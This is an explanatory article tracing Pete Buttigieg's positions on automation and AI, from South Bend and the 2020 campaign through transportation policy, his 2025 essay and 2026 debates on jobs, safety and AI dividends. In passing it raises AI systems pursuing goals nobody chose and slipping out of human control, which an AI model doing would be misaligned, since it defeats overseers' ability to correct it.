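# Pete Buttigieg's warning that politics is underreacting to AI

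## Who is Pete Buttigieg, and how did he deal with automation before 2025?

Pete Buttigieg, a Democrat, was US Secretary of Transportation from 2021 to 2025 and may run for president in 2028. In *We Are Still Underreacting on AI*, a short online essay dated June 24, 2025, he warned that American society, especially its political and policy world, was "dangerously underprepared" for AI's effects on work, wealth and power. He thought managing those changes was likely to become the first task of any president. If elected, he would choose the heads of the agencies that regulate new technology and sign or veto bills passed by Congress.

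Pete Buttigieg was mayor of South Bend, Indiana, a city of just over 100,000 people, from 2012 to 2020. He launched a presidential campaign in April 2019, presenting himself as part of a new generation (McCormick, 2019, *Pete Buttigieg Aims for White House as Part of New Generation*). At a CNN event in New Hampshire the following February, the host introduced him as a man who had been unknown a year earlier and now led the count in Iowa (CNN, 2020). He left the race that March and endorsed Joe Biden, who later made him transportation secretary.

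Buttigieg has held no office since leaving the cabinet. He decided not to run for the Senate in Michigan, and when the journalist Kara Swisher asked him in September 2025 whether he would run for president again, he answered "I don't know", according to the transcript of the Ford School of Public Policy's *Pete Buttigieg & Kara Swisher* (2025). In 2026, after the student interviewers of the Harvard Political Review's *The New American Era* cited a poll that placed him second among Democrats nationally, he told them, "I'm not running for anything right now."

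### South Bend

Automation means having machines or software do work that people did before. Displacement is the loss of jobs, or of whole kinds of job, to automation or trade. People in South Bend had lived with displacement for decades before Buttigieg became mayor. Studebaker stopped building cars there in December 1963, eighteen years before he was born. In a debate on July 30, 2019, he described what the closure had left behind when he was growing up: "Empty factories, empty houses, poverty" (CNN, 2019). He later used the industrial Midwest as a comparison when discussing AI.

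The city he ran had only partly recovered. Government Executive's *Automation and the Future of Work* (2019), a profile from the start of his campaign, put official unemployment at about 4 percent. It also cited an estimate by the Drucker Institute, a management research center, that 10,000 residents had dropped out of the workforce. About half of those still working had jobs in sales or in food preparation and service, and more than 20,000 people worked in manufacturing and transportation. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, who had studied how exposed American regions were to automation, expected medium-sized manufacturing cities like it to suffer most.

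As mayor, Buttigieg displaced some workers through automation. Under pressure to run trash collection on less money, he bought trucks that lifted the bins mechanically rather than raise fees in a poor community. Each crew then needed one fewer person. Trash collection had been one of the most dangerous jobs in the city, and the new trucks reduced injuries, compensation claims and operating costs. The city offered the displaced collectors other municipal work if they earned a commercial driver's license. By his account, half accepted, and the rest had to look for jobs elsewhere.

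Buttigieg told this story often, but he said the newly licensed drivers might themselves be displaced within seven years, and the city would then owe them help again. The case is small and known mainly from his own account, without details of how many people it involved or what became of those who left. Still, it resembles his later approach of accepting the efficiency gains and using public money and effort to move people into other work. It also shows the limit of retraining, since half the workers did not take the offer even though it led to a city job.

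He also chaired the US Conference of Mayors' task force on automation. With money from the charitable arms of Google and Walmart, he was planning a "lifelong learning" system for South Bend that would give people credit for skills learned at work or at home. He was less concerned about narrow technical training than about whether people could adapt repeatedly. Jack Colwell, a longtime political columnist at the *South Bend Tribune*, noted that Buttigieg expected new technology to create new jobs. Colwell found the argument persuasive but doubted that anyone could prove it with statistics.

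### Automation and work in the 2020 campaign

Buttigieg blamed automation for more of the Midwest's job losses than many in his party did. He told a CNN audience in April 2019 that for every manufacturing job lost to trade, several more had been lost to technology and automation, according to OnTheIssues' *Pete Buttigieg on Technology*, a collection of candidates' statements. He gave no source for the ratio there. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a rival for the nomination, held the opposite view, that bad trade policy was the main cause. The cause matters for policy because better trade deals might bring back jobs that went abroad, whereas a factory that automates can grow and still employ fewer people. Buttigieg expected American manufacturing to follow that pattern, so he attacked Donald Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". The Hill's *Buttigieg slams Trump's 'MAGA' slogan as 'false promise'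 to workers* (2019) reported that he called the promise to turn back the clock "not honest" while speaking about automation in San Francisco.

He was just as concerned with what a job gives a person besides pay. He argued that someone who loses a lifelong tie to one employer loses a source of identity and community, and that "some very ugly things" will replace it if nothing better does. At a CNN town hall in March 2019, he said these included substance abuse and white identity politics.

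Yet he did not treat low pay as something technology had simply done to people. In Iowa PBS's *Conversation With Pete Buttigieg* he granted that automation and globalization played a part in inequality, then put the weight on decisions taken in boardrooms and in Washington, beginning with the refusal to raise the minimum wage. His main plan for workers follows that diagnosis. Its text, in Pete for America's *Mayor Pete Buttigieg Introduces A New Rising Tide* (2019), opens with rapid technological change and then turns almost entirely to bargaining power. He proposed:

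- a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour, rising afterwards with median wages;
- union rights for gig workers, meaning people who find work job by job through apps such as Uber, and a stricter test before a company may call someone an independent contractor;
- a right for workers at several competing unionized employers to bargain together, and fines in the millions for companies that interfere in union elections;
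- paid sick and family leave;
- official growth statistics for the poorer 90 percent of Americans, so that a rising total could not hide flat incomes.

He wanted to double union membership. CNN (2019) interviewed him about the plan and noted that it singled out Google, Uber and Lyft for their use of contractors. Nearly all of this would help people who have work, with very little for someone whose occupation has disappeared. In the July debate, when a moderator asked how he would retrain workers at a closing General Motors plant, he endorsed retraining in one sentence and moved on to unions and the minimum wage.

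Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur running in the same primary, started from the problem of disappearing occupations. He proposed a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment from the state to everyone. His version would pay every American adult $1,000 a month. He called it a "freedom dividend", though the amount was fixed and did not depend on profits. A value-added tax, which companies pay at each stage of production and largely pass on to buyers, would help fund it. Yang described the tax as a "tiny slice" of every Amazon sale and Google search, according to MPR News' *October Democratic Debate* (2019). The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that scrutinizes public spending, told Fortune (2019) that a tax at half the average European rate could not cover the payments, so Yang would need a much higher tax, a smaller payment or cuts elsewhere.

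Citing a study, a moderator at the October 15, 2019, debate said that automation could take a quarter of American jobs within ten years, according to the transcript kept by The American Presidency Project. Senator Bernie Sanders promised every displaced worker a government job. Yang objected that most people did not want to work for the federal government, that a jobs guarantee ignored parents caring for children at home, and that targeted federal help tended to end in "failed retraining programs and jobs that no one wants". Buttigieg took no part in that exchange. Called on later, he backed a wealth tax and talked about the empty factories he used to see from his father's car on the way to school.

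Buttigieg was curious but noncommittal about basic income itself. Asked at the March town hall what he meant by a guaranteed income, he pointed to an experiment in Stockton, California, which was paying some residents $500 a month, and said the country was only beginning to learn what such policies do. Knowledge at Wharton listed him among the candidates willing to explore the idea, but the July plan left basic income out. Yang and Buttigieg agreed that technology was displacing workers, but Yang wanted to give people an income that did not depend on having a job, while Buttigieg wanted to make jobs pay better and help people move between them.

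### Automated vehicles at the Transportation Department

An automated vehicle performs some or all of the driving itself, ranging from driver assistance, where a person must watch the road throughout, to cars with nobody at the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency within Buttigieg's department with its own administrator and investigators, was mostly responsible for their safety. American law gives NHTSA no power to approve a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates afterwards and can force a recall. This law explains much of what looks like regulatory philosophy in the record below.

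NHTSA began by collecting information. Its Standing General Order of June 2021 required manufacturers and operators to report serious crashes within a day of learning of them. The order covered driverless cars and cars whose driver-assistance systems were in use within 30 seconds of the impact. A crash was serious if it killed someone or sent them to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In the first ten months or so, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. These counts helped investigators decide where to look, but they came without the number of miles driven, so nobody could calculate crash rates or compare the systems' safety from them alone.

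In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after a series of collisions with parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part, and immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the update was good enough. Autopilot remained in use throughout. NHTSA's staff ran the investigation, and Buttigieg's own contribution was public criticism. He told the Associated Press in 2023 that a company should not call a system Autopilot if the driver must keep hands on the wheel and eyes on the road.

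The reporting order proved useful with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company recalled 950 cars that November, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports and to accept closer supervision. But California's motor vehicle department, which, unlike NHTSA, issues permits, had already taken the driverless cars off the road within weeks of the crash.

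NHTSA also loosened rules that assumed a human driver. In March 2022 it completed a rule, first proposed in 2020 under the first Trump administration, on protecting the occupants of vehicles built without steering wheels or other manual controls. These vehicles had to protect people in a crash as well as ordinary cars do, but manufacturers no longer had to meet requirements that made sense only with a driver's seat and a steering column. The rule did not change separate standards on things such as mirrors. At the Ford School in 2025, Buttigieg complained that his department had a regulation saying exactly where the rear-view mirror must go in a driverless car, and he offered it as an example of the clutter that Democrats should be willing to clear away.

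The most ambitious proposal, AV STEP, came too late for Buttigieg to carry out. NHTSA published it on January 15, 2025, five days before the administration ended. It was to be a voluntary national program for automated vehicles. Companies that joined would submit independent assessments of their safety practices and share more data about their operations, and in return they could obtain exemptions from standards written for human drivers. The program would have separate tracks for vehicles that relied on a human backup and vehicles that did not.

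Buttigieg's successor, Sean Duffy, kept the crash-reporting order but relaxed it. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report a serious crash, and they no longer have to report one involving driver assistance just because a car needed towing. Duffy's framework for automated vehicles, announced in April 2025, took a different approach from AV STEP. It opened an exemption program to American-built vehicles, where previously only imported ones had been eligible. The department did not issue a final AV STEP rule that year.

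Under Buttigieg, the department let a risky technology operate, made companies disclose its failures, and corrected them afterward. That method suits crashes because they happen at a specific time and place, other people usually notice them, and a recall can change the software in every car of the same model. But a firm that hires fewer graduates because a language model does their drafting files no report, and NHTSA had no authority over the jobs of taxi and truck drivers. The vehicle record is therefore fair evidence of how Buttigieg's department handled a physical danger under existing law, but poor evidence of how he would regulate general-purpose AI or support the people it displaces.

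The secretary's own office took a broader and softer approach. In January 2022, Buttigieg issued innovation principles for the whole department, which called for room to experiment and for workers to have a say in new technology. He also set up an outside advisory committee on emerging transportation technology. After Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the department asked companies and researchers where AI could help or harm transportation. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration, another of its agencies, published a roadmap for judging the safety of AI in aircraft. The roadmap distinguished systems that finish learning before installation from those that keep learning in use, which are harder to certify. Like the earlier steps, it did not require companies to do anything.

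Buttigieg did not sound alarmed in public either. On a visit to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh early in 2024, he told students that his hopes for AI were unglamorous: help with email and administrative tasks, and perhaps cities that needed fewer parking spaces once cars drove themselves. He asked who was on "team hopeful", and when more than half raised their hands, he said, "I hope you're right." *Artificial Intelligence is here to stay*, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's account, is a short column about a brief exchange, and he may well have had darker thoughts he did not share.

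## Why does he say politics is underreacting to AI?

Buttigieg's tone had changed by mid-May 2025, a little over a year after the Carnegie Mellon visit. Near the end of a long live interview with The Ink, a political newsletter, he described AI's transformation of labor and society as a challenge on a par with inequality and the crisis of democracy. The essay followed six weeks later. He wrote that he had spent the past few weeks studying AI and the people working on it, and was now convinced that the country was not ready. He did not say whom he had met or what he had read.

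### The essay of June 2025

Buttigieg says that American society in general is underreacting to AI, and the political and policy world in particular, "certainly including the Democratic Party". He grants that AI already gets plenty of media attention, but complains that the attention has not led anyone to prepare.

Buttigieg spends one sentence on the physical dangers of AI and the harm people might do with it on purpose. He calls these dangers "obviously enormous" and says they will take great effort and wisdom to manage. He wants to draw more attention to questions of wealth and poverty, work and unemployment, citizenship and power, and isolation and belonging.

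The essay doesn't explain that order, but Buttigieg gave a reason a month later, in a late July 2025 interview with NPR's Steve Inskeep. In the part published as *Pete Buttigieg has a warning about AI*, he said that people already talked a lot about "the apocalyptic scenarios", whereas the economic effects could be the most disruptive soonest. So he ranks the dangers by how soon they might arrive and how little people discuss them. He could hold that view and still think a catastrophe would be far worse than mass unemployment.

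Buttigieg writes that AI will soon change human life as deeply as the Enlightenment or the Industrial Revolution did. People who study AI often call a system with effects that large "transformative AI", though he does not use the phrase. He asserts the comparison without citing an employment study, a test of what AI systems could do in 2025, or an expert's forecast. He also doesn't mention that many economic historians think British wages lagged well behind output during the first decades of industrialization, which is the part of the history that would help his case most.

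Speed matters more to his case than scale. He expects some of the opportunities and dangers to appear within three to five years, and the wider changes to happen in less than the four years an American student spends in high school. When an economy changes over generations, children can train for different work from their parents', and legislatures have decades to write factory laws and set up pensions. Four years is one presidential term. If he is right about the pace, which he also asserts without evidence, institutions used to slow change will respond too late.

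Buttigieg asks for at least as much "economic and political imagination" as the country needed for the Great Depression, the Second World War, electricity and the internet. The federal government answered the Depression and the war with huge programs but mostly left the internet alone, and he came to regard part of that restraint as a mistake. In the Ford School conversation with Kara Swisher, he recalled that the early attitude to social media was to let a thousand flowers bloom, and said that people who had expected it to strengthen democracy, as he had, "have been humbled". He was not discussing AI at that point, but social media is a better example of underreaction than anything in the essay.

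Buttigieg's central claim is that whether AI does good or harm is "not a technology problem but a social and political problem". He reasons that no technology is good or bad on its own. The same AI could bring prosperity and safety or deprivation and danger, depending on how people use it, whom it helps or hurts and who gets to decide. Those are ordinary political questions, so politicians cannot leave them to engineers. He adds that good policy starts from everyday life, and that AI will affect people as parents, students and employees, so it matters to more than venture capitalists or the owner of a cornfield where someone wants to build a data center.

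This reasoning works well for jobs and income. Two countries could adopt the same software, and one could share the gains widely while the other let a few owners keep most of them. The reasoning works less well for the dangers he set aside. The phrase "how people use it" only fits a technology that people control, and many safety researchers worry about AI systems that pursue goals nobody chose. Keeping such a system under control is partly an engineering problem, however well a government behaves. Buttigieg never denies this, but he leaves it out of his slogan.

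The essay ends without proposing a policy. Buttigieg promised to say much more in the following months, and most of what he added over the rest of 2025 came in interviews.

### Half the entry-level jobs

When Inskeep asked him what the danger was, Buttigieg said whole categories of jobs were at stake, "not in 30 or 40 years, but in three or four", and that half of entry-level jobs "might not be there".

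Three or four years from July 2025 is mid-2028 to mid-2029, and the essay's three to five years run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Neither period has begun as of December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the forecast is right. It will be hard to judge even then, because he said "might" and did not define an entry-level job or say whether he meant half of existing positions or half of new openings. He gave no source for the figure, which closely resembles one from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Buttigieg's claim is much bigger because he did not limit it to white-collar jobs, so it would also cover warehouse hands and kitchen staff.

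He compared the shock with the one he lived through as a child in the industrial Midwest, when trade and automation eliminated many auto jobs in the 1990s. He said AI could be ten times as disruptive, or maybe 100 times, because its effects would be more widespread and happen faster.

Those multiples cannot be a count of jobs on any broad reading. American manufacturing employment stayed at around 17 million through the 1990s, then fell by nearly six million in the decade after 2000. Ten times that loss would be more than a third of all the jobs in the country, and 100 times would be several times more jobs than exist. The arithmetic could work if he meant only the auto jobs in his own region, but he did not say so. The wide range suggests that he was conveying alarm and had no estimate in mind. He does have a reason to expect something worse than the Midwest went through. Young people from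 a town that loses its factory can go to work elsewhere, but they would have fewer places to go if offices in every city were losing jobs at the same time.

Three months later, Buttigieg was more careful about forecasts and more detailed about the Midwest in *Pete Buttigieg*, an episode of the technology investors' podcast All-In recorded in late October 2025. Jason Calacanis, one of the hosts, listed that week's news: Amazon was cutting 30,000 white-collar jobs, UPS was cutting around 40,000 jobs, and a leak had suggested that Amazon hoped to use robots to avoid hiring 600,000 people. Buttigieg said he was seriously concerned but did not want to play "prediction games" about the order of events. He sensibly did not rely on the layoffs, since a company can cut staff for many reasons.

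Buttigieg pointed to a broken promise. When trade and automation (mostly automation, he said) reached northern Indiana, people heard that the economy would grow so much that everyone would be better off. It did grow, but many of them were not better off. This is the best-grounded part of his case, because it does not depend on any forecast about AI. It relies only on the points that a country can get richer while leaving some of its people worse off, and that nobody should treat a promise of general abundance as a plan.

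He also returned to his 2019 point about work and identity, adding that retraining for a job in a growing field may not restore what a worker has lost. In his view, much of today's populism and nationalism comes directly from that loss. On All-In, he extended the idea to professionals, saying that auto workers and electrical workers define themselves by their trade, and that most of the white-collar workers he knows, in fields such as law and software, do so even more. He also mentioned radiology as a field that AI was already changing.

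His evidence here comes from people he knows. Lawyers and programmers also tend to have savings, degrees and contacts that a laid-off machinist lacks, so they may recover sooner. That would protect their income, but it wouldn't answer his point about identity. That point is awkward for him, though, because if people can retrain, find work and still feel that they have lost their place, then the kind of help he offered South Bend's trash collectors can repair only part of the damage.

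### Wealth and power

Buttigieg told Inskeep that, with the right choices, AI could in theory give everyone a shorter workweek and more money. But he said people had heard that promise before, and often the opposite had happened. AI might instead put more wealth and power into even fewer hands during what he already considered a crisis of inequality.

He did not explain how that would happen, but Inskeep suggested that companies could replace workers with technology that very few people control. Most people get their share of the economy through wages. If software does the work, more of the income goes to the software's owners, who can spend some of it on influencing politics. The size of this effect depends on competition among AI companies and on taxes, neither of which Buttigieg discussed in that exchange.

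When Buttigieg said on the All-In podcast that good policy could prevent further concentration, one of the hosts, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, agreed, but took it as a point about technology law. Palihapitiya praised Donald Trump for scrapping the "diffusion rule", a set of limits on exporting advanced AI chips that the Biden administration issued in its last days. He thought the rule would have given the gains to one or two companies. Buttigieg replied that this was not just a question of tech policy. Both men thought AI need not produce only a few winners, but Palihapitiya wanted many companies to have a chance of winning, while Buttigieg was worried about those companies' current and former workers.

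He spoke with Swisher about the power of technology companies in general. When she asked how Democrats could win back the industry's leaders, he wondered whether the party should try to, or should aim instead for "a policy framework where they can't dominate us". He pointed out that some men owned both railroads and newspapers a century or more ago, and that problems that feel unprecedented often have more precedent than people think. This view of history is calmer than the essay's, and it may fit the concentration of wealth better than the speed of AI, for which he has offered no precedent.

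He has said much less about the other items on the essay's list. On citizenship, he told the Ford School audience that social media and AI were shaking "the foundations of knowledge and access to the truth". He named this, along with authoritarianism, as something future generations would judge people by. He made the remark in passing at the end of a 90-minute event and did not say how AI does this or what would counter it.

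### The last war

Much of Buttigieg's warning is for his own party. In the essay he complained that neither the president nor the opposition had made clear what their AI policies were. His complaint about Trump was soon out of date, because the White House published an AI Action Plan in July 2025 that favored faster building and fewer rules. His complaint about Democrats was fairer. Under Biden, their policy was built around the 2023 executive order, which dealt mainly with safety testing, standards and the government's own use of AI. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the party had not agreed on a replacement. Inskeep noted that many members of Congress had called AI the most important issue of their lifetimes, had since done little, and had then come close to banning states from regulating it for ten years.

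Buttigieg told Inskeep that Democrats could be tempted "to fight the last war". He said they should learn from the 2024 campaign, but that the country was already dramatically different from six months earlier and AI was about to change it much more. The period he gave, mid-2028 to mid-2029, includes the next presidential election and the first months of the next president's term. If he is right, a candidate who spends the campaign answering the complaints of 2024 could take office in the middle of a jobs crisis that the party never discussed.

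One practical objection is that most voters worry about prices and rent today, so a party that talks about the labor market of 2029 may seem not to be listening. Buttigieg seems to recognize this. He told Swisher that Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New York, had been right to focus relentlessly on affordability, and he insists on treating AI as part of everyday life, which looks like a way to talk about both. He also told her that people born in his mother's birth year had a 90 percent chance of being better off than their parents, while the odds for people born in his were about even, and that many people under 40 doubt they will ever buy a house. He said young voters who blame the whole system back whoever looks most likely to burn it down. He did not mention AI there, but a collapse in entry-level hiring would hurt these same people.

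Buttigieg also argued that Democrats should not simply restore the government as it was before Trump. Trump had dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. Buttigieg called it "unconscionable" that children had died as a result, but told Inskeep that Democrats would still be wrong to "just tape the pieces together just the way that they were". He told Swisher that the country might also have to redesign the Department of Education from scratch, and perhaps the tax system. Many federal institutions date from the 1940s and 1950s, he said, and by the 2020s they were plainly not well adapted. He was still making the argument that October, when he told David Leonhardt of The New York Times (2025) that the sooner people put their energy into what comes after Trump, the sooner that day would arrive.

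Buttigieg cites AI as a reason why restoring the government to how it was in 2024 would fail even if Democrats managed it. He told Inskeep that AI would create "completely novel challenges" for the next generation of leaders, which even a president with as much concentrated power as Trump could not meet "on today's terms". A restored government would be no better able to respond to mass displacement of workers than it was in 2024. But the examples he gave Inskeep and Swisher came from what Trump had cut, such as foreign aid, which has little to do with office workers losing their jobs to software. He did not tell either of them which institution AI would overwhelm first.

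### Speaker Johnson and the rush to act

In September 2026, the debate over whether politics was underreacting turned to Congress and to the dangers Buttigieg had earlier put second. On September 12, Amodei published an essay proposing that AI companies slow down and adopt more safety measures, and the four biggest AI labs endorsed slowing development. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was already under pressure to call members back from recess to pass a law on AI safeguards. Phifer (2026) reported in the Axios article *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* that Johnson declined the next day. He told CNN that Congress should resist imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" and that the companies could halt their work whenever they liked.

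Buttigieg responded on television that same Sunday. The journalist Aaron Rupar (2026) posted a clip and quoted him as "shocked" to hear Johnson say that Congress should not move too quickly. "You know what is moving quickly? AI," Buttigieg said. He called it deeply dangerous for Congress to do nothing and asked what its members had been doing all this time. The program was probably NBC's *Meet the Press*, because Johnson had appeared on it that day. *Here's More From Pete Buttigieg's Interview With Meet the Press* (Curtis, 2026) also covered Buttigieg's interview for the conservative site Townhall the next day.

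The quoted attack does not address Johnson's reasons for holding back. According to Phifer, Johnson said that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be, that members of Congress understood the technology less well than the people building it, and that the United States must not lose its edge over China. He accepted that some safety measures were necessary and said he would recall the House "if we had a solution". A rushed law could well be a bad one. But Buttigieg's question about what Congress had been doing is a fair reply to Johnson's point about lawmakers' limited understanding, because they had had almost four years since ChatGPT appeared to hold hearings, hire experts and draft bills.

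Johnson had not always opposed haste. In a speech that March, published by Speaker Johnson's office (2026), he told a technology forum that "inaction is unacceptable" and that the country had to move "at the speed that victory demands". He was talking about American dominance in AI, and in the same speech he promised to regulate "only where we must". His two positions are therefore consistent, but they mean he saw much more urgency in building AI than in making it safe.

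Buttigieg's emphasis had shifted too. In 2025 he had blamed both parties and talked mostly about jobs. Now he was criticizing Speaker Johnson, a Republican, in a dispute about safety, while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for "decisive action now" to slow development down. In the remarks Rupar quoted, Buttigieg did not name a bill or any other measure he wanted Congress to pass, or say whether he agreed with Jeffries about slowing down. Johnson held his position. At the end of the month he joined Trump and AI executives at the White House, where he pledged "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

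## What does he think government should do?

Buttigieg does not appear to have published a detailed AI plan by early December 2026. His suggestions are scattered across interviews, usually in a sentence or two. They consist of a few principles, a preference about how to share money, and, since September 2026, a model for safety rules.

### Stopping AI and regulating it

In July 2025 Inskeep asked him whether to seize the moment, try to stop everything or regulate. Buttigieg answered, "I don't think there's such a thing as stopping it," because people in China and many other places were also building more sophisticated AI systems. That is a good argument against one country halting alone, but a weaker one against a halt that the United States and China both agreed to and could verify. It also doesn't address whether stopping would be desirable if it were possible.

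In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a pause on developing more advanced AI, calling on the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates whether they agreed. It also asked about a moratorium on data centers, and whether regulation might make the country lose its place in the AI race. Nobody endorsed the pause. About half did not respond, including Buttigieg, former Vice President Kamala Harris and California's governor, Gavin Newsom.

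His silence is weak evidence of what he thinks, and his 2025 answer is still the best guide to his view of the pause. That answer does not settle the data center question, because a state can stop construction inside its own borders, and New York had already passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, told Axios that a pause was fine, "but then what?" Buttigieg could have answered that a pause would give institutions, which he complains are too slow for AI, time to prepare for displacement.

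He told Inskeep that safety rules were important, but that a government that did nothing else would fail to address job displacement, "because that's not a question of how you regulate a piece of technology". He is right to separate the two. An AI system could pass every safety test and still do a bookkeeper's job for a fraction of the salary. Employers might even replace people faster if they had good reason to trust the system.

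Buttigieg became more specific about safety on September 13, 2026, days after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026), Buttigieg told *Meet the Press* that "of course" AI posed a threat to humanity, and called for federal regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation.

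The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design before airlines can fly passengers in it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor before it runs. A similar AI law would require companies to show that a system is safe before they release it, or perhaps before they train it. That would be far stricter than the self-certification Buttigieg's department oversaw for cars.

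Buttigieg's account of his time as transportation secretary suggests that he can favor strict rules for a technology without wanting to stop it. On All-In in 2025, he recalled that after a door plug blew out of an airliner, officials reconsidered their whole approach to oversight because somebody could have been hurt. He also said he had regulated automated vehicles cautiously because he believed in them and thought the public would accept them if they arrived safely.

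The comparison is imperfect because aviation inspectors have a century of crashes to learn from, while there is no agreed test for whether an advanced AI system will stay under control. Licensing can also protect big companies, which can afford the paperwork. Vice President JD Vance has raised that concern. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a guide from the AI publication Transformer to eight possible presidential candidates including Buttigieg, reported that Vance thought the AI executives' appeals for oversight felt like a "Trojan horse".

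Other Democrats gave more detail that month. Beeton recounted that Representative Ro Khanna of California also wanted an agency like those that regulate nuclear power and airplanes, along with whistleblower protections and criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model. Colvin (2026), in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, reported that Newsom had ordered faster work on a California law calling for independent oversight and "kill switches" that let developers shut down their systems. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wanted inspectors in the leading labs and an international treaty. Buttigieg's comparison indicates a general approach but leaves open which systems would need a license and what requirements they would have to meet.

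### Help that grows with the disruption

Buttigieg considers displacement the most neglected problem, and his main principle for addressing it is that responses should "scale with the level of disruption". He told the Harvard Political Review in 2026 that such responses would be best because nobody truly knew how much change was coming or how fast.

Unemployment insurance already works roughly this way. Spending rises without a new vote in Congress when more people lose their jobs and claim benefits, and it falls when they find work, whereas a fixed budget depends on somebody's forecast. Tying spending to actual job losses is a strength of his position, because someone who expects AI to displace hardly anyone can still support the program, since they would expect it to cost very little.

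The existing system would still miss many of the people he worries about. Unemployment insurance usually requires a record of past work, so a graduate who never gets a first job receives nothing. Most states also stop paying after about six months, which may be too short for someone whose occupation has disappeared. A program that scaled with disruption would need a different way to identify who had been harmed, and Buttigieg has not suggested one.

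He also told the Harvard Political Review that good policy would take the new wealth and use it "to cushion what people are experiencing". But if competition made AI very cheap, employers could replace a great many workers while AI companies earned little, with most of the gain going to customers as lower prices. A fund that depended on those companies' earnings would then run short when people needed it most. The government would have to build up a reserve in good years or cover the shortfall with other taxes.

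The good outcome he described in both interviews, a shorter workweek and more money, also needs something to bring it about. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and AI raises what each produces per hour by 25 percent. The company could move everyone from five days to four at the same weekly pay and produce as much as before. It could also keep 80 people on five days and dismiss the other 20, or keep all 100 on five days and try to sell more. Its choice would depend on demand, labor law and the employees' bargaining power. Buttigieg's 2019 plan to double union membership is directly relevant to that choice, but he did not mention unions or working-hours law when he described the shorter week in either interview.

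### Dividends instead of a basic income

Buttigieg came closest to naming a mechanism when the writer Anand Giridharadas asked him whether he favored UBI. *AI will trigger 'most profound restructuring of labor and capital'*, an undated Substack post by cperegin, includes a clip of the exchange. According to the post's summary, Buttigieg said he was more interested in paying people dividends from the value of technologies that American taxpayers had invested in, such as AI and the internet. The summary indicates that he prefers dividends, but not that he rejects UBI. Giridharadas runs The Ink, so the clip may come from its live interview with Buttigieg in May 2025.

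He reasons that the public, like any early investor, can claim a return if it put in money early. Federal agencies paid for the network that grew into the internet and for decades of university research on AI. The public wouldn't have to show hardship to claim this return, and it may be easier to defend politically than a welfare payment. AI companies can reply that private investors paid for most of the computing behind today's systems, and that the companies already repay the public through taxes. There is no accepted way to calculate how much of a company's value comes from government research. Including the internet would make the pool of money much larger, but it would also make it harder to decide which companies to include, because almost every large company depends on the internet.

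Alaska has run a dividend of this kind since 1982. The state invests part of its oil income in a fund and pays residents a yearly sum, which has ranged from a few hundred dollars to more than $3,000. Residents receive it whether or not they work, as with UBI, but the state doesn't guarantee a particular amount.

An AI dividend would differ from UBI in the same way. With UBI, the government sets the payment and then has to find the money, whereas with a dividend it chooses a source of money and pays out whatever that source yields. The figures below are an illustration, not Buttigieg's plan. They assume 270 million American adults and ignore running costs and any change in how companies behave.

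| Hypothetical source | Total per year | Per adult per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of $20 billion in AI companies' profits | $2 billion | $7 |
| 10% of $100 billion in AI revenue | $10 billion | $37 |
| 10% of $1 trillion in AI revenue | $100 billion | $370 |
| 10% of $4 trillion in profits at all US companies | $400 billion | $1,481 |
| For comparison: UBI of $1,000 a month | $3.24 trillion | $12,000 |

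A 10 percent levy would have to fall on about $32 trillion a year, close to the entire output of the US economy, to pay for a UBI of the size Andrew Yang proposed in 2020. An AI dividend could therefore be a welcome addition to people's wages long before it could replace them.

What the government taxes matters as much as the rate. A tax on revenue raises money even from unprofitable companies, but they may pass the cost on to customers. A tax on profits spares those companies but raises nothing from them. Taxing only AI companies would also miss the gains of a bank or an insurer that uses AI to cut its staff. A tax on all corporate profits would cover those gains, but also a great deal of profit that has nothing to do with AI.

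The size of each payment also depends on how many people receive it. The $10 billion that would give every adult $37 would give a million displaced workers $10,000 each. Buttigieg talks about cushioning people, which suggests payments to the displaced, but he also uses the word "dividend", which suggests a payment to everyone. He may want both, but money spent on one would not be available for the other.

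Public ownership of AI companies would let people benefit when the companies become more valuable, even in years when they make no profit. If a public fund owned 10 percent of AI companies worth $2 trillion and paid out 4 percent of its holding each year, each adult would get about $30 a year. A rise in the companies' value to $10 trillion would raise the payment to $148 without any change in the law, and a crash would lower it just as automatically. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell some shares to raise the cash. To set up the fund, the government would have to buy shares, accept them in exchange for something, or take them by law.

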